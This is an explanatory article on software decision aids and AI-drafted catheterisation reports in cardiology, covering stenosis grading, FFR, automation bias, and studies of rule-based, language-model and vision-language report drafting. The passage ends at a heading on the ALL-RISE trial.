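# Automated reporting and decision support in catheterisation laboratories: clinician over-reliance and responsibility for AI-drafted reports

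## What is a catheterisation report, and who relies on it?

A catheterisation laboratory, or cath lab, is an X-ray room where cardiologists pass thin tubes (catheters) through a blood vessel into the heart and its arteries to find disease and often treat it in the same session. Software now helps with much of this work. Some programs measure how narrow an artery is or advise on treatment, and others draft the report on the procedure. The cardiologist who performs the procedure (the operator) normally reads, corrects and signs the draft. But doctors who receive a plausible number or a finished paragraph do not always check it, and a software error in a signed report can affect later treatment, insurance claims and lawsuits.

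### From chest pain to treatment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 64-year-old woman gets a tight pain in her chest when she climbs stairs, and her doctor sends her for a coronary angiogram, an X-ray film of the heart's arteries. The operator inserts a catheter into an artery at her wrist, steers it to the opening of each coronary artery and injects contrast dye while the X-ray camera records.

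Two coronary arteries leave the aorta, the body's main artery. The left one starts as a short trunk, the left main, then divides into the left anterior descending artery (LAD), which runs down the front of the heart, and the circumflex, which curls round its left side. The right coronary artery usually feeds the underside. Cardiologists split each long artery into proximal, middle and distal parts and also name the side branches, so a report can get the location of a narrowing wrong as well as its severity.

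Her film shows a narrowing, or stenosis, in the middle of the LAD. Its severity is the percentage of the artery's diameter that has gone: an artery 3 mm wide that shrinks to 1 mm has a 67% stenosis. The usual line for a significant stenosis is 70%, or 50% in the left main. Hers looks like "about 70%", which settles little, so the operator slides a wire with a pressure sensor past the narrowing and gives a drug that brings blood flow to its maximum. The result is the fractional flow reserve (FFR):

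FFR = P<sub>d</sub> / P<sub>a</sub>

Here P<sub>d</sub> is the mean pressure beyond the narrowing and P<sub>a</sub> is the mean pressure in the aorta. If they are 68 and 90 mmHg, her FFR is 0.76. Guidelines generally support treating the narrowing when FFR is 0.80 or below, and favour medicines alone when it is higher. The operator therefore goes on to percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), which means opening the artery from inside with a balloon and usually leaving a stent, a metal mesh tube, to hold it open. If the disease had been in the left main artery or in several arteries, the operator might have stopped and asked a surgeon about a bypass.

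Pressure-wire measurements of fractional flow reserve (FFR) often disagree with visual estimates of how severe a narrowing is. Grib, Abras and colleagues (2024), in *Fractional Flow Reserve Implications for Clinical Decision Making in Coronary Artery Disease*, examined 105 narrowings in 63 patients in Chisinau, Moldova. Of the 47 that the first operator had judged moderate (50–74%), eight had an FFR of 0.80 or below. Of the 58 judged severe (75–99%), 11 had an FFR above 0.80. Yet fewer than 10% of coronary procedures use FFR or imaging from inside the artery, according to figures cited in the paper, so most decisions rest on someone's visual reading of the angiogram.

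### What the report contains and who uses it

After the procedure, the operator has to write a report. Kern (2008), in *Cath Lab Documentation*, sets out a typical report in eight parts. It begins with the patient's details, the procedures performed and who performed them. The technique comes next, including the artery of entry and the catheters used, followed by the findings, which cover the pressures, each coronary artery and any PCI. The report then gives complications, X-ray time and contrast volume, and ends with an overall impression and recommendations. Gupta, Boudoulas and Patel, in *Quality Documentation in the Cath Lab*, add the lot numbers of devices, the dose and time of every drug, and a diagram of the coronary tree.

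The report also has a standard electronic version. DICOM's *Cath Lab Clinical Report Templates* (2026), part of the international standard for medical images and related data, requires the report to include the patient's presentation, the procedure, the findings, adverse outcomes and a summary. The PCI section is optional because many patients have only an angiogram. The template is only an example, and manufacturers may replace it.

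The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA/SCAI 2014 Health Policy Statement on Structured Reporting* (2014) calls for a procedure log separate from the physician's report. In *What Really Needs to be in That Cath Procedure Report*, Knapik, writing as a hospital consultant, found that physicians' reports sometimes contradicted the log that staff had kept during the same case.

Reports also need to be ready quickly. The 2014 statement treats a final report within a few minutes of the procedure as perhaps the most important measure of success, while Gupta and colleagues ask for a preliminary report before the patient moves on and a final one ideally within 24 hours. These time limits make a machine-written draft appealing. The idea is older than language models, and in 2008 Kern described systems in which the electronic record generated the report and the physician edited it. The problem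 of checking such drafts is not new either. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessing Interventional Cardiology Physician Attitudes Following Implementation of Structured Reporting* includes, in its list of problems with structured templates, errors from default values that nobody had removed.

Kern thought that three groups read cath lab notes: lawyers, billing and quality staff, and the people caring for the patient. He believed the last group depended on the notes least, because colleagues usually tell them what they need to know. That is plausible for ward staff taking over the patient that afternoon. It is less plausible for a surgeon planning a bypass three weeks later or a family doctor deciding when to stop a blood-thinning drug, because they may have little information besides the report.

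Other readers never meet the patient. Insurers and auditors look for a reason that justifies the stent. Knapik notes that hospitals use the report for billing, for stock control and as a source for registries, the databases used to compare results between hospitals. An omission can distort those comparisons. If a patient arrives in shock and later dies, but the report leaves out the shock, the registry will class her as lower risk than she was and her death will count more heavily against the hospital. Courts also read the report, which Gupta and colleagues call "a legal medical record", though what the operator commits to by signing it is a separate legal matter.

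The operator who writes a cath report also performed the procedure. A radiologist normally reports a scan that somebody else took, and a second radiologist can check every line against the same images. But part of a cath report describes things the film may not show, such as a wire that would not pass, pain when the balloon was inflated, or the reason for changing a catheter. Kern therefore tells staff to record what they saw and did, and never to chart an event before it happens. If a software draft describes something that did not occur, the operator is the person best placed to notice, and if the operator misses it, a later reader may be unable to tell.

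### Two points at which software can cause error

A decision aid is software that gives a measurement, classification or recommendation, and it is used while the patient is still on the table. Suppose a program wrongly estimates our patient's FFR at 0.86 from the film alone. If the operator believes the estimate and skips the pressure wire, the patient goes home with a narrowing that needed a stent. An error in the other direction leaves somebody with a permanent stent for no good reason.

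A draft report has its effect later and on more people. If it puts her stent in the circumflex instead of the LAD, the harm comes when the next cardiologist or a surgeon plans treatment around a stent that is not there. A wrong measurement from the first program can also pass into the draft and from there into the registry. The 2014 statement's motto for data was "collect once, verify often, use many times", and automation makes collecting and reusing data much easier than verifying it.

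McAuliffe (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Cath Lab*, similarly distinguishes extractive software, which measures or classifies what is already in the data, from generative software, which produces new text or images and can generate confident but false statements. He points out that extractive tools have been in daily use for over a decade to measure angiograms and analyse pressures and images from inside the artery. Software that forecasts complications during a procedure is much less mature. Padda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the cath lab*, found that such systems were largely conceptual or at an early stage, and that most published models had worked only on past cases.

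### How far cardiologists disagree

Judging whether software has misgraded a stenosis requires a correct grade for comparison, which is hard to establish. In *Interobserver Variability of Coronary Stenosis Characterized by Coronary Angiography*, by Shivaie, Tohidi and colleagues, three cardiologists at Toronto General Hospital, each with experience of at least 1,000 angiograms, independently graded the films of 200 patients and reached 77.4% overall agreement. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *CARDEA* to motivate their model, which reads angiograms and answers in text.

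The 77.4% is the plain average of 17 intraclass correlation coefficients, one for each artery or part of an artery, and not the share of cases on which all three readers agreed. Each coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between patients rather than from the readers or chance, and it equals 1 when the readers give identical numbers. The coefficients varied widely, with 0.90 for the left main and 0.92 for the proximal LAD, but 0.54 for the middle of the circumflex. Some of the disagreement was about names, since two readers who saw the same 80% narrowing but assigned it to different side branches counted as disagreeing. The readers also favoured round numbers, and nobody wrote 76% or 89% for any of the 660 recorded stenoses.

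Grib and colleagues measured something closer to what people usually mean by agreement. Three cardiologists, each performing more than 300 PCIs a year, reviewed the 105 narrowings again without seeing the FFR and said whether they would treat each one. They were unanimous on 82 (78.1%), and the similarity to the Toronto figure is a coincidence. The majority wanted to treat 60, of which nine had an FFR above 0.80, and to leave 45, of which four had an FFR of 0.80 or below. Following the FFR would therefore have reversed 13 of the majority's decisions (12.4%). These narrowings were ambiguous and had already seemed worth measuring, so agreement is presumably better on arteries that are plainly healthy or nearly blocked.

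Experts differ so much partly because a flat film of a branching, curving structure makes vessels overlap and look shorter than they are. Lee and colleagues note that this can hide how severe a narrowing is. There is also no formal rule for which view to use. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Conversations in Cardiology*, an exchange among American specialists, Morton Kern reports the worst view, while Jim Blankenship averages the views when a narrowing is clearly lopsided. Both methods are defensible, but when such a narrowing measures 70% in one view and 30% in the other, Blankenship reports 50%, and only Kern's 70% reaches the threshold for treatment. Kern puts the spread among experts at 20 percentage points either way.

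In the same exchange, Allen Jeremias describes a survey in which almost 500 cardiologists graded five intermediate narrowings, and the answers for each ranged from 30% to 90%. Ajay Kirtane objected that the survey left out severe disease and gave no clinical background. His objection is fair, but a decision aid would be most useful for intermediate narrowings. Readers also tend to give higher figures than computer-assisted measurement does. Cardiovascular Business' *Interpreting angiograms* describes a 2013 study by Brahmajee Nallamothu and colleagues in which physicians' visual estimates of stenosis were higher by 8.2%.

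The courts have faced the same difficulty. Prosecutors accused Richard Paulus, a cardiologist in Kentucky, of exaggerating stenoses to bill for unnecessary procedures, and a jury convicted him in 2016. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that a degree of blockage is a subjective opinion and cannot be false, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Twisted Path to New Trial for Dr. Paulus* recounts. An appeal court disagreed and reinstated the verdict in 2018. In 2020 the same appeal judges ordered a new trial because the defence had never seen a hospital audit that put his misdiagnosis rate at 7%, compared with the nearly 50% that government experts had given in testimony. The second jury acquitted him on one count and the judge declared a mistrial on ten, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Partial mistrial for Kentucky doc accused of unneeded surgeries to defraud insurers*. His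 lawyers announced the dismissal of the charges in January 2024 in PR Newswire's *Federal Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kentucky Cardiologist*.

Some statements in a report are definitely right or wrong, such as whether the operator placed a stent and in which artery. Estimates of narrowing are harder to judge. If a program gives 65% where the operator would have written 75%, its estimate may be no further from the operator's than a colleague's would be. Calling either figure an error requires an outside standard such as fractional flow reserve (FFR), and even FFR measures the narrowing's effect on pressure, not the width of the artery.

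### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a clinician to act on output that is wrong. For example, the software misplaces the edge of an artery and reports an 80% narrowing, and the operator puts in a stent without looking at a second view that would have shown 50%. It can also lead a clinician to miss what the output leaves out. For example, a draft describes narrowings in the LAD and the right coronary artery but not a third one in the circumflex, and the operator, who reads the draft for mistakes, finds none and signs it. The omission is probably harder to catch because every sentence in the draft is true.

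Over-reliance means accepting software output that is wrong, for whatever reason. The operator who trusted the FFR estimate of 0.86 over-relied on it, whether out of habit or for lack of time to use the wire. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. For example, an operator who has seen a program raise false alarms over overlapping vessels might also dismiss its warning about a real 60% narrowing in the left main. A safeguard that only makes doctors more suspicious can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a fair test has to count both.

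Anchoring is the influence of a first value or statement on a later judgement. For example, an operator who would have estimated a stenosis at 60% unaided sees the software's 80% and settles on 70%, even though she looked at the film herself. A referral letter that mentions "severe LAD disease" could have the same effect. In the cath lab, this influence is hard to detect afterwards because 70% is well within the range that experts give for the same film. To detect it, a researcher has to know what the operator would have said without the software.

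## How does software draft the report, and how good are the drafts?

Some programs draft the report by applying fixed rules to a diagram of the coronary arteries that staff have filled in. Others use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to turn dictation, the procedure log or a completed form into prose. The newest programs use a vision-language model, which takes the angiogram as input and produces text.

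In an invented case, a 71-year-old man has an angiogram because of chest pain. It shows a 60% stenosis of the left main coronary artery and no other narrowing. The operator notices the stenosis, mentions it to the staff in the room and goes on to the next patient. An hour later the draft report is ready for signature, but it lists the left main as normal. A left main stenosis of 50% or more would normally lead to a discussion with a surgeon. If the operator signs the draft uncorrected, a family doctor who sees only the report would have no reason to arrange that discussion.

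### Fixed rules

*Cardiac Cath AutoSummary Logic* sets out the rules for one such program in the Synapse reporting system. Staff mark each narrowing on a drawing of the coronary tree and enter its percentage and other properties, such as calcium or a sharp bend. The program first checks whether the right coronary artery or the circumflex supplies the back of the heart, because that determines the order in which it lists the arteries. It then looks up a word for each percentage.

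| Stenosis entered | Word in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Patent |
| 11–20% | Luminal irregularities |
| 21–30% | Minimal |
| 31–40% | Mild |
| 41–50% | Moderate |
| 51–70% | Obstructive |
| 71–80% | Significant |
| 81–90% | Severe |
| 91–95% | Critical |
| 96–99% | Subtotal occlusion |
| 100% | Total occlusion |

The program then puts the segment name, severity word, percentage and properties into a fixed sentence, so the man's report should contain the line "Left Main: Obstructive 60% stenosis". It uses separate rules to write the impression, which gives the overall severity and the number of diseased vessels, then repeats every lesion that is "obstructive" or worse. After PCI, the program also lists the balloons and stents from the inventory, the highest inflation pressure and the remaining narrowing.

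The program cannot misread 60% as normal, but somebody may forget to mark the left main or type 6 instead of 60, which would make the artery "Patent". When all the arteries are normal, the impression begins "No disease noted in the Left Main" and names the other three. Leaving this man's drawing blank would presumably produce the same sentence. If a narrowing in his right coronary artery were marked but the left main were not, the all-normal sentence would not appear, and the left main would be missing from the list of lesions.

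The program uses the same severity words for every artery, although the threshold for a significant stenosis varies. A left main stenosis of exactly 50% is significant, but the program calls it "Moderate" and doesn't list it in the impression. This must happen fairly often, since cardiologists favour round numbers. A 60% stenosis of the LAD is below the usual 70% threshold, yet the program describes it with a stronger word and lists it in the impression. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who goes straight to the impression could misjudge which patient needs a surgeon.

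The rules do not seem to catch contradictions either. Several sample sentences in the manual describe a 70% or 90% stenosis that is also an "acute total occlusion", although an occluded artery is 100% narrowed. The program joins up whatever staff have ticked. Its great advantage is that the same entries always give the same sentence, so a hospital can test every rule in advance, and an operator who finds a mistake in the text can usually trace it to the diagram.

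### Language models that write from dictation, logs and forms

When a language model drafts the report, the operator dictates during or after the procedure, and speech recognition turns the recording into text. The hospital's software adds the log, any completed form, and an instruction (the prompt) to produce a report in a certain layout. The model then generates the report piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it.

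This method can handle phrases that no rule anticipated, such as "tight left main, call it sixty", but it can also make errors that a lookup table cannot. In the invented case, the operator mentioned the stenosis aloud but perhaps not into the microphone, and a log of catheters, drugs and times would not include it. If the layout has a line for each artery, the model may fill the gap with "normal", the most common entry for the left main. Speech recognition could also turn "sixty" into "sixteen", so that the draft describes a trivial 16% irregularity.

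The closest evidence on this kind of drafting comes from echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart). Syryca, Gräßer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of echocardiography reports using artificial intelligence*, gave ChatGPT the measurements from 13 fictional and eight real cases and asked for a report, a diagnosis and advice. Two cardiologists jointly judged 18 of the 21 reports fully acceptable and three borderline. ChatGPT misinterpreted 16 of 299 measurements (5.3%). It omitted the severity of an abnormality six times, misgraded a borderline value four times, and six times concluded too much from a single number, for example about a narrowed aortic valve.

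Cardiologists sign whole reports, so the share of reports containing an error matters as well as the 5.3% error rate. According to the paper's list of affected cases, the 16 errors fell in nine of the 21 reports (43%). Most were grading errors that would not have changed treatment. ChatGPT also flagged impossible entries, such as an aorta 600 mm wide, which fixed rules often fail to do. The study was small and did not compare the drafts with reports that cardiologists had written from the same numbers. It also did not test whether the person signing would correct the errors. A randomised trial of AI-drafted echocardiogram reports provides better evidence on that question.

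The results carry over only partly to the cath lab. An echocardiogram form is almost entirely measurements, whereas a cath report also has to record what happened and in what order. A model that drafts one from dictation has to match each finding, pressure and device to the right artery.

Several groups have tested that ability in reverse, by giving a model a finished angiography report and asking it to fill in a form. At Leiden University Medical Center, van der Loo, van der Valk and colleagues used 1,000 Dutch reports on patients with a heart attack or unstable angina, keeping 300 for the final test (*Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction*, 2025). The hardest question was which artery had caused the attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct for 76% of reports with only instructions and a few examples, and for 87% after further training on labelled reports. The best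 models that could run on the hospital's own computers reached 52% and 63% with the same two methods.

The two human annotators averaged 94%, though the comparison slightly favours them because the correct answers were the ones they had agreed on after discussion. The marking was also strict: an answer that named only one of two responsible arteries counted as wrong. On simpler questions GPT-4o did as well as the humans. After further training it identified the treatment plan in 98.7% of reports and the presence of bypass grafts in 99.6%. But it also wrongly labelled 10 of the 300 reports as showing no significant coronary disease. This is the same kind of error as the left main one, and in this test the correct finding was in the text.

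Pressure measurements are a stricter test because a number is either right or wrong. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?*, took 1,342 Portuguese reports by 15 cardiologists at a Lisbon hospital. They asked several models for every FFR value and every instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR), a similar pressure ratio that needs no drug. Each form had ten fields, one for each measure in each of five vessel groups, and 86.4% of the fields should have stayed empty. A program that extracted nothing at all would therefore have been 86.4% accurate, which is why the team used other measures:

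- Precision is the share of the values a model reports that belong there.
- Recall is the share of the real values that it finds.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

One of the best models, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, had a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.88. It missed about 210 of the 1,820 measurements and filled in about 235 fields that should have been empty. When it put a value in the right field, the number was exactly right 94% of the time. Fixed text-search rules found only 73% of the measurements and got 89% of those numbers right. Morgado and colleagues regard an invented value as worse than a missing one. They are surely right about draft reports, where an FFR of 0.76 in the wrong field could justify a stent in the wrong artery. Their figures count a value in the wrong field twice,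 once as missing and once as invented.

The team tried two remedies, but neither helped overall. Deleting any extracted value that did not appear word for word in the report also removed correct readings of typing errors, such as 0.93 for ",93". Restricting the models to text that fitted the form helped one medical model that otherwise never kept to the format, but it lowered the F1 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS from 0.88 to 0.72.

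The best extraction result comes from a San Francisco study, *DeepCORO-CLIP* (Harrabi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). To test an image model, the team used the language model DeepSeek-V2 to extract stenosis percentages from free-text reports. A manual check of 100 reports found 99% accuracy. Copying a stated percentage is evidently much easier than working out which artery caused a heart attack. Where a report gave only a word, the team replaced it with a standard number, such as 70% for "severe". AutoSummary prints "Severe" for 81–90%, so a 90% stenosis reported by AutoSummary and then converted by the team's method could be recorded as 70%, even if both systems worked as designed.

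These studies used reports that cardiologists had already organised. Drafting from live dictation is probably harder because it includes interruptions, corrections and background talk. *Large Language Models in Interventional Cardiology* (2026), a review, names documentation as one of the uses best supported by current evidence, but the evidence for drafting is thinner than this suggests. The result it gives for procedural reports comes from the Leiden extraction study, and it lists automatic generation of structured reports among possible near-term applications.

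### CARDEA, a model that writes from the film

A vision-language model has to find the stenosis itself rather than rely on somebody mentioning it. Lee and colleagues built CARDEA at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 30 billion parameters.

An angiogram consists of several short films from different angles, and many frames are useless because there is too little dye in the arteries. CARDEA first selects the frame from each film that shows the arteries best and labels it as left, right or unusable. On 48 test films from five patients, the chosen frame was on average 0.6 frames away from the range experts had marked as usable. In a separate test, the labels were 99% accurate. CARDEA then processes the selected frames together and produces a chain of reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning can include the coordinates of boxes around arteries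 or narrowings, so a cardiologist can see which part of the image each step refers to.

The program could miss the man's left main stenosis at either stage. It may discard the only view that shows the narrowing. In 86 of the 412 outside cases used to test report writing, CARDEA did not identify both a left and a right view but still produced a report. Even in a well-chosen frame, an overlapping vessel may hide the narrowing. A still image also doesn't show the movement of the dye, which an operator watching the film can use.

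Lee and colleagues trained CARDEA in three stages on public datasets. They first taught it to draw boxes around arteries and narrowings. They then needed examples of reasoning that used such boxes. Writing these by hand would have been expensive, so they had the original Qwen model write them, using the boxes and a guide to deciding which artery supplies the back of the heart. They kept only the explanations that reached the right answer.

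The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates 13 answers to the same question, a fixed rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This requires questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the patient's SYNTAX score, a measure of how complex the coronary disease is, exceeds 32. For questions about a whole examination, the score is:

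R = 0.2F + F × (0.8A + 1.2B)

F is 1 if the response has the required format, A is 1 if the answer is right, and B is 1 if the answer is right and the reasoning contains at least one valid box. Otherwise, each is 0. A correct answer scores 2.2 with a box and 1.0 without one. A wrong answer scores 0.2 for its format, however many boxes it has.

The rule does not check whether the box is in the right place. When the team left out the examples from the second stage, the model still learned to include boxes, but the typical box covered 76% of the image, compared with about 1% when the examples were included. When they removed the reward for boxes, only about 5% of answers contained one and accuracy hardly changed, so CARDEA's accuracy does not come from the boxes. The team did not test whether the boxes reflect the evidence behind an answer. A box around the left main would still be useful because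 it shows the operator where to look, but only 75% of the written reports came with a box anywhere in the reasoning.

CARDEA was not trained to write reports, because no simple rule can score free prose. Lee and colleagues tested it on AngioCAD, a set of angiograms they had kept out of training. The original Qwen model scored 0.513 out of 1 on the severity of disease in each artery. The score fell to 0.452 and then 0.373 over the first two stages of training, then rose to 0.686 after reinforcement learning. The team hypothesise that imitating examples taught the model only the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning taught it to combine the views. Each stage was trained only once.

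### Why a report that always says "normal" can score well

Lee and colleagues also scored a dummy report that called every artery normal for every patient. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of how closely a text matches a reference, the dummy scored 0.81 and CARDEA scored 0.35. The dummy also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves (0.77 to 0.74), but it scored only 0.312 on severity.

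ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, allowing for gaps. If that series has L words, the score is 2L divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference for the invented case might be "Left main 60% stenosis, LAD normal, circumflex normal, right coronary normal", which has 11 words. The dangerous draft, "Left main normal, LAD normal, circumflex normal, right coronary normal", has 10 words and shares 9 of them with the reference in the same order, so it scores 18/21, or 0.86. A correct draft might read "There is a 60% narrowing of the left main. No other disease." It has 12 words but shares only "left main" in the same order, so it scores 4/23, or 0.17.

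The AngioCAD test had the same problem on a larger scale. The dataset contains grades for each segment but no written reports, so the team generated reference texts from the grades in a fixed format. Most of the graded segments (74%) were normal. The dummy report used the same format and so matched most of the words, whereas CARDEA phrased its findings more freely.

The severity score ignores wording. A second language model, Google's MedGemma, reads each report and labels the left main, the LAD, the circumflex and the right coronary artery as diseased or normal. An ordinary program compares these labels with the dataset, calculates F1 for "diseased" and for "normal", and averages the two. The dummy never finds a diseased artery, so its F1 for "diseased" is 0. It finds every normal one, so its recall for "normal" is 1 and its precision is p, the share of arteries that really are normal. The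 average is then:

½ × 2p / (1 + p) = p / (1 + p)

A result of 0.312 means p is about 0.45. Although 74% of the segments were normal, fewer than half of the arteries were entirely normal, because one diseased segment makes the whole artery count as diseased.

In an example from the paper's appendix, the left main, the circumflex and the right coronary artery all had disease. CARDEA found the disease in the left main and the right coronary artery but called the circumflex normal, so it got three of the four arteries right. The dummy got only the LAD right. The reference text for this patient uses "normal/nan" for segments without a recorded lesion, but in CARDEA's instructions "nan" means that an artery is absent or not visible. A real report should never merge "normal" with "not seen", since "not seen" would prompt an operator to look at the film again.

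The score of 0.686 counts any narrowing of 1% or more as disease, including irregularities that nobody would treat. When the team sorted arteries into three groups (normal, narrowed by up to 50%, and narrowed by more than 50%), CARDEA's score fell to 0.508. The 0.686 score also pools all four arteries, so it does not show how often the model misses a left main stenosis. Cardiologists did not write reports on the same films for comparison. They would not score 1.0 either, given how much experts disagree, so their score is needed to judge CARDEA fairly.

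### Other models that read angiograms

Automatic scores also conflicted with expert judgement in an earlier Japanese project. In *CAG-VLM*, Nakamura, Kodera and colleagues (2025) trained three vision-language models on 889 images with short expert summaries. One cardiologist then rated each model's drafts for 107 test images. PaliGemma2 had the best automatic score for medical content but got the lowest rating, partly because it often recommended "watchful waiting" without any medicines. The highest-rated model, which the team named CAG-VLM, averaged 7.2 out of 10.

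That rating is hard to reconcile with the error counts. CAG-VLM never confused the left and right coronary arteries, but 76 of its 107 drafts (71%) gave the wrong segment number, and 27 (25%) had errors in detecting stenoses. In one example, it placed a 75% stenosis in the neighbouring segment and reported it as 90%. A cardiologist with the film open may find such a draft a helpful start and correct the number in seconds, but someone who reads the report without the film gets the wrong information. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that an expert must sign every report.

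Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model directly on angiograms and their reports. According to Lee and colleagues, its reports were poor, and Jiang's team blamed the training data, which paired each set of images with one long report and no intermediate steps. Jiang's model and CARDEA located narrowings about equally well, so CARDEA's advantage in reporting may come from how it learned to combine findings. However, the two teams did not test their reports on the same cases.

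*MAC-XA* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also aims to combine views. The same point on an artery appears in different places on films taken from different angles, and real films have no labels showing which points match. The team therefore used CT scans of 38 patients to generate 68,096 artificial angiograms with artificial narrowings, so that the correct matches were known from the geometry. They then tested the model on 50 real cases without further training. A single-view version had an F1 of 59% for naming the exact segment on artificial films, but only 26% on real ones. Matching several views added about 10 points to the F1 on real films and about 23 points to agreement on severity. A clinician had already excluded films with poor image quality, so everyday results would probably be lower.

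DeepCORO-CLIP produces text more cautiously, by filling in a template instead of composing prose. Harrabi and colleagues trained it at the Montreal Heart Institute on 203,808 films from 28,117 patients. It learned to match films with the reports that described them, and then to estimate the stenosis in each of 18 segments. The template turns these estimates into a report, much as AutoSummary does with a diagram, except that the software fills in the numbers. It cannot invent a complication, but it can print a wrong percentage in a sentence that otherwise reads normally.

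DeepCORO-CLIP's estimates of narrowing compare well with those of doctors. On 662 examinations, two independent readers measured the narrowings with computer assistance, and a third settled large disagreements. DeepCORO-CLIP differed from the readers' values by 13.6 percentage points on average, while the original clinical reports differed by 19.0. In the invented case, an error of 13.6 points could turn the man's 60% narrowing into 46%, which is below the threshold for the left main artery, and an average cardiologist's error could also put it below that threshold.

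The model is also good at ranking. On 4,249 examinations in San Francisco, it gave a diseased left main artery a higher score than a healthy one in about 95% of random pairs. But a report requires a yes-or-no result, and at the threshold the team chose in Montreal, the model detected 85% of significant stenoses and correctly classed 70% of the other segments as normal. Only 8.4% of segments had a significant stenosis, so about four in five of its positive results would have been false. Its normal results for single segments were more reliable, with more than 98% correct. However, among patients who did not have PCI, it classed 1,493 as normal overall, and 89 of them (6%) had at least one significant stenosis.

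General models without special training are improving too. The original Qwen3-VL scored 0.513 for severity against the dummy's 0.312, so the 2026 review's summary goes too far in stating that current language models cannot interpret angiograms directly. The body of the review says only that they do so imperfectly. *Large Language Models in Interventional Cardiology* also warns that many published results come from outdated versions and probably understate what newer ones can do.

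### What hospitals use now

Rule-based drafting is routine technology. AutoSummary is part of a commercial reporting system, and Western Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, keeps the manual on its imaging server. Among the image models, DeepCORO-CLIP is the closest to clinical use. It runs inside the Montreal Heart Institute's network, where it receives films automatically from the cath lab and produces a templated report. In a test on 24 examinations, this took about four seconds. The test measured speed, but not whether operators made better decisions or signed more accurate reports.

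CARDEA, CAG-VLM and MAC-XA are research models. Anyone can download CARDEA, but Lee and colleagues say it needs testing against expert cardiologists before clinical use. Language models that draft from dictation or logs are easier to introduce, because a hospital can add a general model to its existing records system without access to the films. Whether such software counts as a medical device is a separate legal question.

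## Do decision aids change how heart patients are treated?

Suppose a man has a narrowed coronary artery with a true fractional flow reserve (FFR) of 0.82, just above the 0.80 threshold, and a decision aid estimates it at 0.79. The operator had planned to leave the artery alone but now puts in a stent.

The software changed the decision, but the new decision is better only if the man does better with the stent than he would have done without it. Over-reliance is a separate matter, because the operator accepted a wrong number but may have done the man little harm. A narrowing this close to the treatment threshold tends to do about as well with either treatment. Large trials have compared decisions and their results, but they seldom show whether operators accepted wrong numbers.

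### How software gets a number from the film

To measure a stenosis, a program picks a frame in which dye fills the artery well, marks the pixels that belong to the artery and measures the artery's width along its whole length. It then compares the narrowest point with a nearby stretch that looks healthy.

In a Korean test of such software, the arteries averaged 0.86 mm wide at the narrowest point and 2.9 mm where they were healthy, a stenosis of 70% (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *Cardiologist user experience of artificial intelligence-based quantitative coronary angiography*). If a program used a slightly diseased stretch 2.6 mm wide as the healthy reference, it would calculate the same narrowing as 67%, below the usual threshold for a significant stenosis.

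Estimating FFR takes more work. The program combines views from different angles into a three-dimensional model of the artery, then calculates how much pressure the blood would lose on its way through. For friction in a straight tube, the loss is:

ΔP = 8μLQ / (πr⁴)

Here μ is the viscosity of blood, L is the length of the narrowing, Q is the flow and r is the radius. Real arteries also lose pressure to swirling beyond the narrowing, but friction alone shows why the tracing matters so much. With 90 mmHg in the aorta, an FFR of 0.82 means that pressure drops by 16.2 mmHg across the man's narrowing. Suppose all of this loss is friction and the program draws the narrowing 5% too thin, which is 0.05 mm in a channel 1 mm wide. The calculated loss grows by a factor of 1/0.95⁴, or 1.23, to 19.9 mmHg, and his calculated FFR falls to 0.78.

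The film also doesn't show maximum blood flow, which FFR requires. A pressure wire measures the effect of that flow directly, after a drug has maximised it, whereas software has to assume or estimate the flow. According to the review *Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, two products, FFRangio and vessel FFR (vFFR), use a fixed-flow model and take the pressure in the aorta from the catheter. A third, quantitative flow ratio (QFR), usually estimates flow from the number of frames the dye takes to move along the artery. The review reports that FFRangio was 92% accurate and vFFR 90%, with the wire as the standard. The majority view of Grib and colleagues' three cardiologists matched the wire for 88% of narrowings, but these were not the narrowings used to test the software, so the figures do not show that software is more accurate than judgement by eye.

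Ajay Kirtane, a cardiologist at Columbia University who has used FFRangio for years, describes how it is used in Cath Lab Digest's *The ALL-RISE Trial* (2026). The operator films the artery from three angles. The software suggests which views to use and traces the arteries. Someone marks the narrowing, and the calculation takes about a minute. A nurse or technologist can start the process, but a physician must review the tracing. Kirtane usually leaves the tracing unchanged and occasionally adjusts it.

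The software's readings still vary from one attempt to the next. If errors around the man's true FFR of 0.82 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 0.80 cutoff is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 standard deviations below the true value. About 34% of readings would then fall at or below the cutoff and support a stent when the wire measurement would not. A narrowing with a true FFR of 0.78 would have the same 34% chance of a reading above the cutoff.

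An error of 0.05 is realistic for careful work. *Reproducibility of Quantitative Flow Ratio* (Campo and Erriquez, 2022) found that the differences between repeated QFR readings of the same films had a standard deviation of 0.08. If both readings contribute equally, each has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Narrowings near the treatment cut-off are also common. *Diagnostic Performance of In-Procedure Angiography-Derived Quantitative Flow Reserve* (Westra, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) found that 32% of narrowings had an FFR between 0.75 and 0.85.

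### ALL-RISE: similar outcomes, more stents

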